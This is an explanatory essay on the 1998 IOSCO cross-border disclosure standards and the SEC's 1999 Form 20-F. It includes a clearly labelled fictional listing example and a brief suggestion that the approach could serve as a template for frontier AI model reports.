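# The IOSCO disclosure standards, the 1999 Form 20-F, and a common template for frontier AI model reports

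## Background: how a company reports to regulators outside its home country

In September 1998 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of stock market regulators, endorsed a common list of the information a company should give investors when it sells or lists its shares abroad. A year later the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewrote Form 20-F, its basic form for foreign companies, around that list. The regulators had agreed on the questions a company must answer but not on accounting rules, and each still reviewed the answers itself. This is a possible precedent for governments that now want reports from the developers of advanced AI systems. Judging whether it is a useful one requires knowing what companies filed before 1998 and why they disliked doing so.

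### The disclosure document

A company that offers shares to the public must first describe itself in a disclosure document, which may be a prospectus, a listing document or a registration statement depending on the country and the occasion. In a London speech titled *Extraterritorial Application of the United States Securities Laws*, SEC commissioner Thomas (1981) described the prospectus as a truthful document about the company and the transaction, and said the seller must deliver it to every purchaser.

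The document includes financial statements, such as the balance sheet and the income statement. The rest is non-financial disclosure, which covers what the business does, its risks, who runs it and what they earn, who owns it, and the terms of the share sale. IOSCO worked on accounting and non-financial disclosure in separate projects, and the 1998 list is part of the non-financial project.

The regulator usually reads the document before investors and their analysts do. *Harmonization of Disclosure Standards for Cross-border Share Offerings* (Hicks, 2002) describes the usual order, in which the company prepares the document, the regulator examines it, and the company then publishes and distributes it. Some regulators can reject a document outright, while others can only delay the sale until they are satisfied that the company has answered every item. Both leave investors to decide whether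 the shares are a good buy. A company that sells only to wealthy or experienced buyers avoids most of this process, because such buyers are assumed to be able to demand the information themselves.

### Why three countries meant three documents

A company's home country is where it has its legal seat or its main listing. Any other country where it offers or lists securities is a host country. There is no global securities regulator, as Hicks points out, so a company that wanted investors in three countries had to satisfy three sets of disclosure rules, a position he called "exasperating".

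By the mid-1980s some very large companies were offering shares in several countries at once. In 1983 Alcan Aluminum and Bell Canada Enterprises each did so in the United States, Canada and Japan. In 1984 British Telecommunications offered more than three billion shares, worth about $4.5 billion, in those three countries and the United Kingdom. The SEC cited these offerings in February 1985, when it published a staff comparison of the American, British and Canadian rules. Seligman (1988) summarises the staff's findings in *The Internationalization of the Securities Markets*.

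All three countries required a company to describe its business. The American rules listed details the description might include, such as the backlog of customer orders and the supply of raw materials, while the British and Canadian rules gave only the general instruction. The countries also differed on what a company had to disclose about its managers' pay, experience and shareholdings, and about its results in each line of business.

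Procedure and liability also differed. In Britain the London Stock Exchange did most of the reviewing, and a company made no offers until the day it printed its whole prospectus in the national newspapers. American and Canadian companies could make offers, though not sales, during the review. Under US law and the laws of Ontario and Quebec, a company was absolutely liable for a false statement in its prospectus, whereas a British company could plead that it had reasonably believed the statement. The same statement could therefore carry a different legal risk in each place, which gave lawyers a reason to want different wording.

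Accounts were the hardest part. The staff found differences in the treatment of research and development costs, foreign currencies and inventories, among other things. The United States asked for a reconciliation, a statement showing how a company's accounts would differ under US accounting rules. Suppose a company spends 50 million on development, and its home rules let it spread the cost over five years. It charges 10 million this year and reports a profit of 100 million. If it had to charge the whole 50 million at once under US rules, the reconciliation would subtract the remaining 40 million, giving a profit of 60 million, ignoring tax. Canada asked for a similar statement. Britain did not, provided the accounts met the standards of the International Accounting Standards Committee, which accountants' associations had set up in 1973.

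The host regulator had its own dilemma, which Hicks describes. If it demands as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones, the foreign companies may raise their money elsewhere, and other countries may retaliate. If it demands less, domestic companies bear a cost that their foreign rivals avoid, and regulators may start to undercut one another in what critics call a race to the bottom, though Hicks sees reason to doubt that any such race has taken place. Strict rules also don't protect investors who buy foreign shares in foreign markets, where they may get even less information. SEC Commissioner Bevis Longstreth reported in 1982 that American investments in foreign securities had grown from $19.6 billion in 1971 to $62.1 billion in 1981.

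### Three ways to handle overlapping rules

The host country can apply its own rules in full, and the United States came close to doing so. A foreign company that sold shares to the American public had to meet American disclosure requirements as well as those of its home country. The Cato Institute's *Regulation of International Securities Issues* objected that compliance was costly and might force a company to keep two sets of accounting records.

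Under mutual recognition, the host regulator accepts a document that the company prepared, and the home regulator reviewed, under home-country rules. The United States and Canada have done this for each other's established companies since 1991. This arrangement saves the company a lot of work, but the host regulator has to trust both the foreign rules and the foreign officials who apply them.

With a common template, several countries agree on a list of items, but each still applies its own law and review to the document. The IOSCO standards are an example, since IOSCO (1998) endorsed a single disclosure document on the understanding that each host country would still review or approve it. Countries can also combine approaches. According to Hicks, European Union members around 2001 had agreed on minimum contents for a prospectus and also recognised one another's approvals.

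In 1985 the SEC asked the public to comment on two approaches. Under the reciprocal approach, the United States, Britain and Canada would accept one another's documents if they met minimum standards. Under the common prospectus approach, the three countries would negotiate a single set of disclosure standards. Reciprocity was simpler, but it might leave American investors with less information than the SEC's existing forms gave them. A common prospectus would make companies from different countries easier to compare, but it was unclear whether the countries could agree on one, and whether one regulator or all three would review it.

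Seventy respondents sent comments. Many thought the common prospectus was ideal, but the majority favoured reciprocity because it would be easier to carry out. By July 1987 the SEC was developing a reciprocal scheme as an experiment.

A common template requires less trust between regulators than recognition does, because each regulator still reads the document itself. For the same reason, it saves the company less work. Which is better depends on how much the regulators already trust one another. In 1985 the SEC was asking about three countries with a good deal in common, so the preference for recognition is understandable, but it should not count against common templates in general.

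### Form 20-F and the American system before 1999

US law classes most foreign companies, but not foreign governments, as foreign private issuers. A foreign company qualifies if US residents hold no more than half of its voting shares. If they hold more than half, it still qualifies provided that most of its executives or directors are neither US citizens nor US residents, no more than half of its assets are in the United States, and it does not run its business mainly from there. For example, a Swiss manufacturer with 60 per cent of its votes held by US residents would qualify if its managers, factories and head office were all in Switzerland.

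In the 1990s, foreign private issuers could use special forms and were exempt from the US rules on soliciting shareholders' votes. Their insiders did not yet have to report their shareholdings. The issuers also did not have to file quarterly reports, and the SEC (1994) listed this exemption among its concessions to foreign practice.

The SEC had kept separate forms for foreign companies since the 1930s, and in 1979 it adopted Form 20-F. A company used the form to register when it listed its shares in the United States, and then to file its annual report, due within six months of the end of its financial year. With limited exceptions, Canadian companies could not use it. Thomas explains that, in the SEC's view, a foreign company that listed on an American exchange or sold shares to the American public had entered the market voluntarily, and so should disclose nearly as much as a domestic company.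 A company whose shares merely happened to trade in the United States could instead send the SEC whatever it had published at home.

The SEC had first proposed a stricter form. Foreign companies objected that parts of it clashed with their countries' commercial practice, accounting principles and ideas of privacy, and the SEC gave way on several points:

- A company could report its managers' pay as a single total, without naming individuals.
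- It could report revenue, but not profit, for each line of business, adding an explanation where the two told materially different stories.
- It had to disclose managers' personal interest in the company's transactions only where foreign law already required this.
- It could keep its home-country accounts if it disclosed the material differences from US principles.

The form offered two levels of accounting disclosure. Item 17 required the company to discuss those material differences. Item 18 required the same discussion plus nearly all the other information that US accounting rules would have called for, including pension information and results by line of business. Companies could generally use Item 17 for an annual report, but most of those raising new money needed Item 18.

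Form 20-F alone did not cover the sale of new shares. In November 1981, as Thomas (1982) recounts, the SEC proposed an integrated disclosure system for foreign issuers, and it adopted the system in 1982. The system was meant to spare a company that already published a full annual report from repeating all of it each time it sold securities. How much a company could leave out depended on its size and its record.

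| Form | Who could use it | What investors received |
|---|---|---|
| F-3 | Companies with three years of SEC filings, the last year's on time, and at least $300 million of voting stock in outside hands worldwide | The terms of the offer, with a reference to the latest Form 20-F |
| F-2 | Companies already filing Form 20-F that met either the three-year test or the $300 million test | The terms of the offer, together with a copy of the latest Form 20-F |
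| F-1 | Any other company eligible for Form 20-F | A prospectus containing the Form 20-F information in full |

The SEC weighed investor protection against access when it set the size test. It had proposed $500 million worldwide and $150 million in the United States, but settled on the lower figure because it feared that very few foreign companies would otherwise qualify for the shorter forms.

These changes made Form 20-F less burdensome but did not make it usable in Tokyo or London, and a company still wrote it for one regulator. The SEC had acknowledged in 1979 that the form was "an important step, but only a step" towards international harmonisation, and it repeated those words in *International Disclosure Standards* (1999), its proposal to rewrite the form.

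### IOSCO and its 1989 study

Regulators could negotiate a common document through IOSCO, a non-profit association dating from 1983. At the time of the standards, it had about 160 members, including government agencies, stock exchanges and other self-regulating bodies. Its Technical Committee, made up of 16 agencies from the larger and more developed markets, including the SEC, did much of the relevant work.

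IOSCO cannot bind its members, so a text that every member endorses may still have no legal force in any of their countries. As the SEC explained, many members must first take further action at the national level. This is still the case. IOSCO's final report on what listed companies should disclose after going public adds no mandatory requirements, according to Structured Retail Products' *Iosco issues secondary market disclosure guidance*.

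In 1987 the Technical Committee began to study how companies were selling shares in several countries at once and what problems they met. The study led to a September 1989 report, *International Equity Offers*. Its recommendations are in an appendix to a later IOSCO survey with the same title, *International Equity Offers* (1996). They begin with the claim that raising capital would be much more efficient if a company could use a single disclosure document in every country where it chose to sell. The working party saw two main routes to this. Countries could harmonise their standards, or they could accept the document a company had prepared for its home market. The working party thought the second route more feasible where the two countries' rules followed the same model and served the same purpose.

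The working party recommended that regulators help companies use single documents "whether by harmonization of standards, reciprocity or otherwise", but only where this was consistent with their legal mandates and with investor protection. This cautious recommendation committed nobody to anything. The working party was more direct about accounts, calling the acceptability of financial statements in several countries a "critical factor" in getting to a single document. It also wanted regulators to look for ways to coordinate their reviews, so that a company would not have to wait on several unrelated timetables.

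IOSCO's annual meeting supported the recommendations that same month and, in IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents' Committee on International Equity Offers* (1989), asked the Technical Committee to help countries carry them out. One recommendation was for a yearly survey of changes in national rules. The 1996 edition, which covers 16 jurisdictions, includes two changes that made things easier for foreign companies. Belgium had introduced a fast track under which its regulator took one day to check that a file was complete and two to eight days to examine it, and Australia had excused certain very large foreign companies from its new rules on continuous disclosure. But each country had designed its own concessions, so seven years after the study there was still no single document, and a company still needed local advice to find out which concessions applied to it.

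### Reports on AI models

In AI, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own thresholds for which companies qualify. A model report describes one AI model's capabilities and risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it put in place. Developers often publish it as a system card. A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and manages severe risks across all its models. A model report could refer to the safety framework for whatever does not change between models, similar to how a company filing Form F-3 referred to its latest Form 20-F.

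The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each drawn up reporting duties for frontier developers. Much like British Telecommunications in 1984, a developer that offers the same model in all four places has to describe one thing to several authorities that word their questions differently. Could those governments, and others, agree on one model report while each kept its own law and its own right to review what the developer files?

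## The 1998 IOSCO standards: what regulators agreed and what they left out

The standards IOSCO endorsed in September 1998 have two parts. Part I is the common core, ten items of information that every host country would request in the same words. Part II lists what particular countries wanted to add. The regulators agreed on much of what a company should disclose about its business, managers and owners, but on much less about accounts, forecasts and legal responsibility.

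### How the regulators reached a common text

After the 1989 study, IOSCO's Technical Committee asked its standing committee on multinational disclosure and accounting to find ways to make a single disclosure document possible. According to IOSCO (2001), non-financial disclosure became an important focus of the standing committee's work. On accounting, the committee followed the work of the International Accounting Standards Committee. The SEC (1999) described the resulting standards, which IOSCO endorsed nine years after the study, as the product of several years of negotiation among the regulators of the major developed markets.

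The regulators already had a comparison of their national rules, updated through yearly surveys. The 1996 questionnaire covered how long each regulator took to clear a prospectus, how many years of audited accounts it required, how old the latest balance sheet could be, and whether foreign companies had to reconcile their accounts to local rules. The officials responsible for the survey came from Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Mexico, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Meredith Cross of the SEC chaired the group.

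Some of these officials did not work for securities commissions. Japan sent officials from its Ministry of Finance, Switzerland from its stock exchange, and Britain from both the London Stock Exchange and the Securities and Investments Board. Wolff's *Implementation of International Disclosure Standards* points out that in many countries the exchange sets and enforces the disclosure rules. An agreement among government commissions alone would therefore have excluded some of the people who could carry it out.

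Several of the survey's questions have an answer in the final text. For example, Part I requires three years of audited accounts, the latest no more than 15 months old. The question about reconciliation has no answer there because the regulators left accounting rules to each host country.

### What the resolution asked of members

IOSCO's Presidents' Committee passed the resolution, which called the ten items a "high common denominator" of the members' disclosure systems. Under the standards, a company from a lenient country has to disclose more than it does at home. If the items had covered only what every country already required, stricter regulators would have added their other requirements as national extras. The SEC considered the items comparable to its own requirements in protecting investors.

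The resolution recommended that members take all "necessary and appropriate" steps to accept the listed information in their own jurisdictions, but it set no deadline. Members could keep their rules for domestic companies, because the standards were an alternative for foreign ones. A foreign company could instead follow the host country's ordinary rules, if the host country allowed it.

Because the endorsement had no legal force, IOSCO encouraged companies to check that a host country had put the standards into effect before relying on them. The SEC adopted the standards for the United States in September 1999, when it rewrote Form 20-F.

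### The ten items of Part I

Each item in IOSCO's *International Disclosure Standards for Cross-Border Offerings and Initial Listings by Foreign Issuers* (1998) opens with a short statement of purpose, then lists what the company must provide.

| Item | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| I. Identity of directors, senior management and advisers | Names and addresses of its directors, senior managers, main bankers and lawyers, and of its auditors for the past three years |
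| II. Offer statistics and expected timetable | The number of shares on offer, the price or the method of setting it, the opening and closing dates, and how buyers pay for and receive their shares |
| III. Key information | A five-year financial summary, its capital and debts, its plans for the money it raises, and its risk factors |
| IV. Information on the company | Its history, products, markets, subsidiaries and factories, its revenue by activity and region, and any dependence on particular patents, customers or suppliers |
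| V. Operating and financial review and prospects | Management's explanation of why results changed from year to year, the company's cash and borrowing, its research spending, and known trends |
| VI. Directors, senior management and employees | The managers' experience, pay and shareholdings, the directors' terms of office, the board's audit and pay committees, and the number of employees |
| VII. Major shareholders and related party transactions | Its large shareholders, anyone who controls it, and its dealings with insiders and affiliates since the start of the last three financial years |
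| VIII. Financial information | Audited group accounts for three years, more recent interim accounts where necessary, major lawsuits, dividend policy, and significant changes since the last accounts |
| IX. The offer and listing | Past share prices, the underwriters and their fees, any existing shareholders who are selling, and the dilution that new investors will suffer |
| X. Additional information | Its share capital, articles of association and material contracts, exchange controls, taxes on shareholders, and where investors can inspect documents |

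Some countries let a company file a general document each year and add a short note whenever it sells shares. For these countries, IOSCO later separated the information that changes slowly from the information that changes with every sale. Items IV, V, VI and VIII went into the yearly document, and Item II and most of Item IX went into the note. The SEC and a forum of European regulators had each tried this division and reached very similar results, which suggests that the items have fairly clear boundaries.

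Some items leave much more to the company's judgement than others. Under Item III, a company must disclose the risks that are "specific to the company or its industry" and make the offer speculative or highly risky. A general warning that share prices can fall would not qualify. Its examples include a lack of recent profits, dependence on a few customers, and important patents about to expire. IOSCO encouraged companies to list their risks in order of priority but did not require it. The company still decides which risks are serious enough to include.

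Item VII leaves less room for judgement. It defines major shareholders as the "beneficial owners of 5% or more of each class of the company's voting securities". A beneficial owner is anyone who has the power to vote or sell the shares or who receives their economic benefit, even if the share register lists another name. The definition also covers shares a person has the right to acquire within 60 days. A fund that holds 3 per cent through a bank, with options to buy another 2.5 per cent next month, would therefore count. The company must name the fund only if it knows of the holding or can learn of it from public filings.

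Item V asks for management's judgement and gives fairly precise instructions. If revenue rose materially, management must explain how far the rise came from higher prices, larger volumes or new products. The company must also say whether, in its opinion, it has enough working capital for its present needs, and if not, how it will find the rest. These requirements are useful because a company could otherwise describe its results at length without explaining them.

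Under Item VIII, the last audited accounts may be up to 15 months old, or 12 months for a company's first public offering unless the host regulator allows more. If the document appears more than nine months after the financial year ends, the company must add interim accounts for at least the first six months of the new financial year. For example, a company whose financial year ends in December would have to include them in a document dated November.

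Regulators who agreed on an item did not always agree on how much a company must say under it. Under Item VI, for instance, a company must disclose each director's pay only if its home country requires this or the company has already published the figures. This resembles the SEC's 1979 concession on managers' pay, and it lets two foreign companies listed on the same exchange answer the same item quite differently. Home-country rules can also require a company to disclose more. If a company's home country sets the threshold for major shareholders at 3 per cent, for example, the company must use that figure abroad as well.

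### Part II: what each country could still add

Part II has twenty headings. Under each, selected countries summarise their own requirements or refer to the relevant law. IOSCO said it kept these matters out of the common core because some concerned particular industries, some existed in only a few countries, and national rules on others varied too widely for a common wording.

If the regulators had copied into Part I the rules that only a few countries had, every company would have had to comply with them everywhere. Hong Kong, for example, required new applicants to include valuations of their land and buildings, and only the United States required a company to disclose whether it had promised to cover its directors' legal liabilities. A company listing only in London would have needed both the property valuation and the statement on directors' liabilities, and the common document would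 have become longer than any of the national ones it was meant to replace.

Forecasts were a harder problem because national rules differed on whether a company should make them and who had to check them. Luxembourg required companies that lacked three years of accounts to provide three-year forecasts, prepared or examined by an independent expert. In Britain, accountants and the company's sponsor, the firm that brings it to the exchange, generally had to report on a profit forecast. Japan neither required nor prohibited forecasts. The SEC encouraged them if they had a reasonable basis. A 1995 US law protected some companies from liability for forecasts that proved wrong, but it did not cover a company's first public offering, so a forecast that Luxembourg required could be a legal risk in the United States.

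Countries also disagreed about who had to vouch for the document. Under European Union law, those responsible for it, usually the directors, had to declare that to the best of their knowledge it was accurate and omitted nothing important. Mexico also required signatures from the broker and an outside lawyer. Several regulators required a notice, each in its own wording, telling investors that approval of a document was not an endorsement of the shares. Investors seem to have gained little from these differences in wording, but the statements were tied to national liability rules that a committee of securities regulators could not rewrite.

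Some countries required further disclosures from companies in banking, insurance, mining, and oil and gas. In those countries, the common core covered a smaller share of a bank's or an oil company's required disclosures than of a manufacturer's.

Part II is also incomplete. It covers only certain countries, as examples, and IOSCO advised companies to check whether the requirements had changed and whether other countries had similar ones. A company still needed a local lawyer in each host country to look for additional items. According to Wolff, some national differences would remain even if countries adopted identical wording, because local regulators would interpret it differently.

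### What the standards do not cover

The standards apply when a company offers shares to the public for cash or lists them outside its home country. They cover ordinary shares, preference shares, and options and warrants to buy shares. They exclude debt, including bonds that investors can convert into shares. IOSCO dealt with debt later, in a separate set of principles. The standards also leave out takeovers, exchange offers and other transactions with their own disclosure rules, as well as investment funds and start-ups with no operating history.

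The standards also do not cover what happens after the shares begin trading, when the company has to follow each country's rules on reporting important news. The 1989 working party had found major differences among these rules, and IOSCO attributed the differences to local law, trading systems and attitudes to disclosure. A company could therefore enter three markets with much the same document and then have to file three different sets of continuing reports.

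The most important omission is accounting. Item VIII specifies which financial statements a company must include and how many years they must cover, but the host country decides which accounting and auditing rules it will accept. Investors could receive three years of accounts from two companies and still be unable to compare their profits. Wolff argued that a common prospectus "simply will not be possible" until countries agree on accounting standards. This is correct if he meant one document that a company can file everywhere unchanged. But the regulators could agree on everything else first, and they would probably have had no agreement in 1998 if they had tried to settle accounting before the rest.

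Five jurisdictions also limited which foreign companies could use the standards:

- Australia excluded New Zealand companies that had, or were seeking, an Australian listing.
- Canada excluded American companies that used the two countries' mutual recognition scheme, and Canadian companies offering shares within Canada.
- The European Union did not treat an offer as cross-border if a company registered in a member state made it only within the Union.
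- Hong Kong accepted only companies that had their main listing on an exchange it recognised and that met its accepted standards of business conduct and disclosure.
- The United States excluded Canadian companies using the recognition scheme, and foreign companies that failed the test for a foreign private issuer.

Most of the North American and European exclusions left existing arrangements in place. A Canadian company that could already use its home document in New York had little to gain from a common template. Hong Kong's condition is more surprising because Hong Kong would review the document itself but still wanted assurance about the company's home market.

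### Rules for the document as a whole

Answering all ten items may not be enough, because most countries also require a company to disclose anything else that is material, meaning important to an investor's decision. Part II shows that countries define this differently. The US Supreme Court held in 1976, in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder is substantially likely to think it important. In Ontario, a material fact was one that significantly affected the price or value of the shares, or could reasonably be expected to. European Union law did not use the word "material" and required companies to disclose whatever investors needed to make an informed assessment.

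These definitions can lead to different results. Suppose a professional body once reprimanded a company's finance director for careless record-keeping. The news might not move the share price, so the company could have a good argument for omitting it in Ontario. An American court might decide that a reasonable shareholder would want to know. The SEC could not have negotiated this difference away, because the American definition comes from the courts.

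A company may leave out an item that does not apply to it, though it should give equivalent information if it can. Some host regulators also let companies withhold trade secrets, proprietary information, or information that the law required them to keep secret. Each country set its own conditions, so a company might be allowed to withhold something in one country and have to publish it in another. European regulators could allow an omission if disclosure would seriously harm the company and the omission was unlikely to mislead investors about essential facts. In Mexico a company could ask to withhold information that gave it a competitive advantage, but it had to explain why and could not withhold anything about acts it had already completed. The American entry on omissions mentions only financial statements.

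Some countries also require a company to publish locally any information important to shareholders that it has made public elsewhere. The rules of the strictest country in which a company lists can therefore determine what investors in the other countries learn. This makes documents more alike even without an agreement on their contents.

The document must also stay accurate until the sale or listing takes place. If a significant change occurs after publication, or the company finds a significant error, it must publish an update or correction. The procedure again depends on the country. European regulators had to approve a supplement to the prospectus, whereas Mexico accepted a press release.

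The order of the headings is optional, though IOSCO recommended following it so that investors could compare documents more easily. A company can refer to its accounts instead of repeating information that appears there. The document must be in a language the host country accepts. France's securities regulator had allowed foreign companies to publish a prospectus in English with a French summary, but in December 2000, Wolff reports, the country's highest administrative court struck down this rule and held that such a prospectus should be in French. A company selling shares in Paris and New York would then have needed at least one full translation of its document.

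### An example: listing in London and New York

Veldt Pumps is a fictional South African company that makes irrigation equipment. It is already listed in Johannesburg, and in early 2001 it decides to sell new ordinary shares for cash and list them in London and New York. It qualifies as a foreign private issuer. Its accounts are in rand and follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Committee. A family owns 30 per cent of the company and a pension fund owns 4 per cent.

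By this time, as Wolff explains, Britain had exempted foreign companies that followed the IOSCO standards from certain of its listing rules, but they still had to comply with the rest. Veldt's document would therefore look roughly like this:

| Part of the document | London | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Business, risks, management, results and contracts | Common text | Common text |
| Price, number of shares and dilution | Common text | Common text |
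| Major shareholders | The family and the pension fund, because the threshold is 3 per cent | The family only, because the threshold is 5 per cent |
| Taxes, exchange rates and local shareholdings | British taxes, sterling rates and holders in Britain | American taxes, dollar rates and holders in the United States |
| Accounts | Three years of audited accounts | The same accounts, plus a reconciliation to US rules |
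| Legal responsibility | A declaration by those responsible for the document, usually the directors | An explanation of how Veldt's foreign location may affect investors who try to enforce US law against it |
| Other national additions | Details of its significant subsidiaries, and a place in or near the City of London where investors can inspect documents | Its exposure to market risk, and any promise to cover its directors' legal liabilities |

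The common text would probably fill most of the pages outside the accounts. For example, Item IX defines dilution as the gap between the offer price and the company's net book value per share. If Veldt sells shares at £5 and its latest balance sheet shows a net book value of £2 a share, it reports immediate dilution of £3 a share in both cities, and its lawyers need to check that passage only once.

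The row on taxes and exchange rates is different, because all of it comes from Part I. Both countries ask how their own investors will be taxed, so Veldt needs a British answer and an American one. Agreeing on common wording would not remove this work, and should not, because a shareholder in Leeds does not need an explanation of American tax.

Veldt can easily handle some of the remaining differences by putting the fuller disclosure in both versions. It can name the pension fund in each, since the 5 per cent threshold does not prevent it from saying more, and it can treat its subsidiaries and market risks the same way. Investors in each city would receive a little more than their own regulator requires, and Veldt would have fewer versions to keep consistent.

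The accounts cost more to prepare. Britain was already accepting foreign accounts that met international standards in the mid-1980s, but the SEC kept its reconciliation requirement when it proposed to adopt the IOSCO items. The SEC expected that companies could use their core document in many countries with "a minimum of tailoring". That is a fair description of Veldt's sections on its business and management, but its accountants would still have to calculate its profits and assets under American rules.

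The two regulators would also review the document separately. If the SEC asked for a fuller account of a lawsuit after London had approved its version, Veldt would have to amend the London document or leave British investors knowing less than American ones. If the lawsuit was important to shareholders, a host country with a rule on equivalent information would require the amendment.

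## The 1999 Form 20-F: how the SEC wrote the standards into US law

IOSCO let each member decide how to accept the ten common items. The SEC rewrote Form 20-F around them, which made them compulsory for every foreign private issuer that used the form, including companies whose only foreign listing was in the United States. The SEC could have kept its existing form and let foreign companies use the items as an alternative, which is how IOSCO had described the standards.

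### From proposal to adoption

The SEC proposed the change on 2 February 1999 and asked for comments by 12 April. It received fifteen letters, at least four of them late. The SEC reported that all fifteen supported harmonisation in general, and that analysts and institutional investors were the most favourable. Podesta (1999), writing for the Investment Company Institute, which represents American investment funds, was pleased that the standards did not take a "lowest common denominator" approach. American funds owned more than $500 billion of foreign securities at the end of 1998, so they had good reason to want fuller disclosure from foreign companies. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen (1999) also gave general support.

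Three large American law firms objected to important parts of the proposal: Cravath, Swaine & Moore (1999), Shearman & Sterling (1999) and Sullivan & Cromwell (1999). Cravath noted at the end of April that no foreign company had yet written to the SEC, and suspected that few people in the market understood what the changes would mean. Most foreign companies had been busy with their 1998 annual reports when the proposal came out. Cravath asked for a revised proposal, a detailed analysis of every added disclosure, and a second round of comments.

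The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* lists the eight letters sent electronically, none of which came from a company that would have to file the form. The law firms' letters are probably the best evidence of what those companies thought, though the firms also stood to lose business if foreign clients stayed away from the United States.

Sullivan & Cromwell also objected to the timing of the public consultation. IOSCO had circulated a consultation document among its members in May 1998, but the SEC asked the American public for comments only after IOSCO had endorsed the final text. The firm suggested that the SEC could have published a fairly final draft of the standards together with its plan for Form 20-F. The criticism is fair, because by February 1999 a lawyer who wanted an unclear phrase changed was asking the SEC to depart from wording it had already agreed with other regulators.

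The SEC adopted the rule on 28 September 1999, essentially as proposed and without a second round of comment. It took effect on 30 September 2000. Companies registering for the first time had to use the new form from that date. Existing filers had to use it for annual reports on financial years ending on or after that date, so a company with a December year end had until 30 June 2001. Companies using the shorter Forms F-2 and F-3 did not have to comply until their first annual report on the new form was due.

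### Fitting the common text into the form

The ten IOSCO items replaced Items 1 to 14 of the old form, apart from Item 9A on market risk.

| New item | What it replaced |
|---|---|
| 1. Directors, senior management and advisers | No single old item |
| 2. Offer statistics and timetable | No old item; a separate SEC regulation covered these topics |
| 3. Key information | Item 8 (selected financial data) |
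| 4. Information on the company | Items 1 and 2 (business and property) |
| 5. Operating and financial review | Item 9 (management's discussion of results) |
| 6. Directors, senior management and employees | Items 10, 11 and 12 (directors and officers, pay, and share options) |
| 7. Major shareholders and related party transactions | Items 4 and 13 (control of the company, and management's interest in transactions) |
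| 8. Financial information | Item 3 (legal proceedings), and a separate rule on the age and content of accounts |
| 9. The offer and listing | Item 5 (the market for the shares), and parts of the separate regulation |
| 10. Additional information | Items 6 and 7 (exchange controls and taxes), and Item 14 as it applied to shares |
| 11. Market risk | Item 9A, kept and renumbered |
| 12. Securities other than shares | Item 14 as it applied to other securities |
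| 13. Defaults and unpaid dividends | Item 15, kept and reworded |
| 14. Changes in the rights of security holders | Item 16, kept and reworded |
| 17 and 18. Accounts and reconciliation | Items 17 and 18, kept in substance with the same numbers |

The new form kept most of the old subjects but renumbered them. The main additions concerned the sale of shares, which the SEC had previously covered elsewhere. The SEC moved them into Form 20-F to keep the common items together, but didn't require companies to answer most of them in an annual report. The SEC's explanation of the rule listed defaults and changes in securities as Items 12 and 13, but they were Items 13 and 14 in the form itself, which had a new Item 12 for bonds and other securities.

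Market risk is the risk of losses from movements in interest rates, exchange rates or prices. The SEC considered disclosure of it important but kept it outside the ten items because regulators had not reached a consensus. In *International Reporting Issues*, a speech he gave as a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, Olinger (1999) described one resulting conflict. A British accounting standard required financial institutions to include market risk disclosures in their accounts, which made the disclosures subject to audit. The SEC required similar disclosures outside the accounts and did not require an audit. A British bank could not follow both rules, so the SEC's staff agreed to waive the American instruction as far as necessary.

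In the ten items, the SEC kept IOSCO's wording as far as it could, so that companies would recognise the form as the American version of a text other countries also accepted. Where a sentence did not suit American practice, the SEC usually left it unchanged and added an instruction below it.

Item 1, for example, requires a company to name its "principal bankers and legal advisers". Sullivan & Cromwell asked whether "bankers" meant commercial banks, investment banks or lenders, and warned that people might wonder whether being named increased a banker's or adviser's legal liability. The SEC kept the words but added that a company has to name them only if another country requires it, and that naming them would not by itself make them "experts" or "sellers" under US securities law.

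Item 9 requires the addresses of all the underwriters, the banks that commit to sell or buy the shares. Sullivan & Cromwell said the SEC had not required these addresses since 1942, and that in an American offering the final group of underwriters might not exist until the company set the price. The SEC again kept the sentence but let companies give only the lead underwriters' addresses.

This method made the American items easy to compare with IOSCO's, but a company that read only the items could misjudge its duties. For example, the instruction on bankers and lawyers exempts a company from naming them unless another country requires it.

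Instructions could also create problems. The SEC had proposed to say that the "administrative, supervisory or management bodies" in the IOSCO text corresponded to the executive officers of an American company. Sullivan & Cromwell replied that in continental Europe such bodies are closer to an American board of directors. The SEC dropped the comparison and told companies to look at the functions that members of these bodies perform.

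The new wording made it hard to tell how much the requirements had changed. Shearman & Sterling asked the SEC to identify which revisions required different disclosures and which only reworded an old requirement. The SEC said it could not identify every example, but it explained several in the adopting release. Lawyers who had used the old form for years still had to compare the two versions line by line.

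### What changed for companies

The SEC considered the old and new forms broadly comparable, but several changes affected what foreign companies had to reveal.

#### Owners and managers

The SEC lowered the threshold for disclosing major shareholders from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the level that already applied to American companies. Most commenters who mentioned this change supported it. But Cravath argued that 10 per cent was still a reasonable concession to countries with long traditions of confidentiality, where shareholders might also worry about their personal security. It suggested letting companies describe private shareholders without naming them, but the SEC kept the requirement to give names.

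The new rule was stricter for foreign companies than for American ones in its definition of a beneficial owner. IOSCO's definition covered people who only received the economic benefit of the shares, and the American one did not. Sullivan & Cromwell gave the example of a founder's widow who receives the dividends on more than 5 per cent of a family company's shares but has no say over them. An American company would not have to disclose her interest. The firm asked the SEC to remove the reference to economic benefit, but the SEC kept it in the final form.

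Companies also had to disclose each manager's shareholding separately, where the old form had allowed a single total for the group. But if a manager owns less than 1 per cent of a class of shares and the exact holding is not already public, the company can state that the holding is below 1 per cent instead of giving the exact figure. The rules on managers' pay still deferred to home-country practice.

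The SEC withdrew a 1979 concession on transactions with insiders. Under the old form, a company reported these transactions only if it had already disclosed them to shareholders or otherwise made them public. Sullivan & Cromwell accepted fuller disclosure in principle but wanted to keep this limit, because it expected many officers and shareholders to see the change as an invasion of their privacy. The SEC removed the limit and gave relief only for ordinary loans by banks and similar lenders. For some companies, this was a bigger change than the new 5 per cent threshold, because they could no longer rely on home-country practice to keep such dealings private.

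#### The age of the accounts

Under the old rules, a foreign company could sell shares in the United States using audited accounts up to 18 months old. The new rules cut that limit to 15 months and required interim accounts after nine months rather than ten.

Suppose the financial year of Veldt Pumps, the fictional South African company from earlier, ends on 31 December. Under the old rule it could have used its audited 1999 accounts until the end of June 2001, but under the new one it can use them only until the end of March. Its annual report for 2000 is not due until 30 June, so unless it finishes its 2000 accounts early, it may go through what lawyers called a blackout period, when it cannot sell shares to the American public for up to three months.

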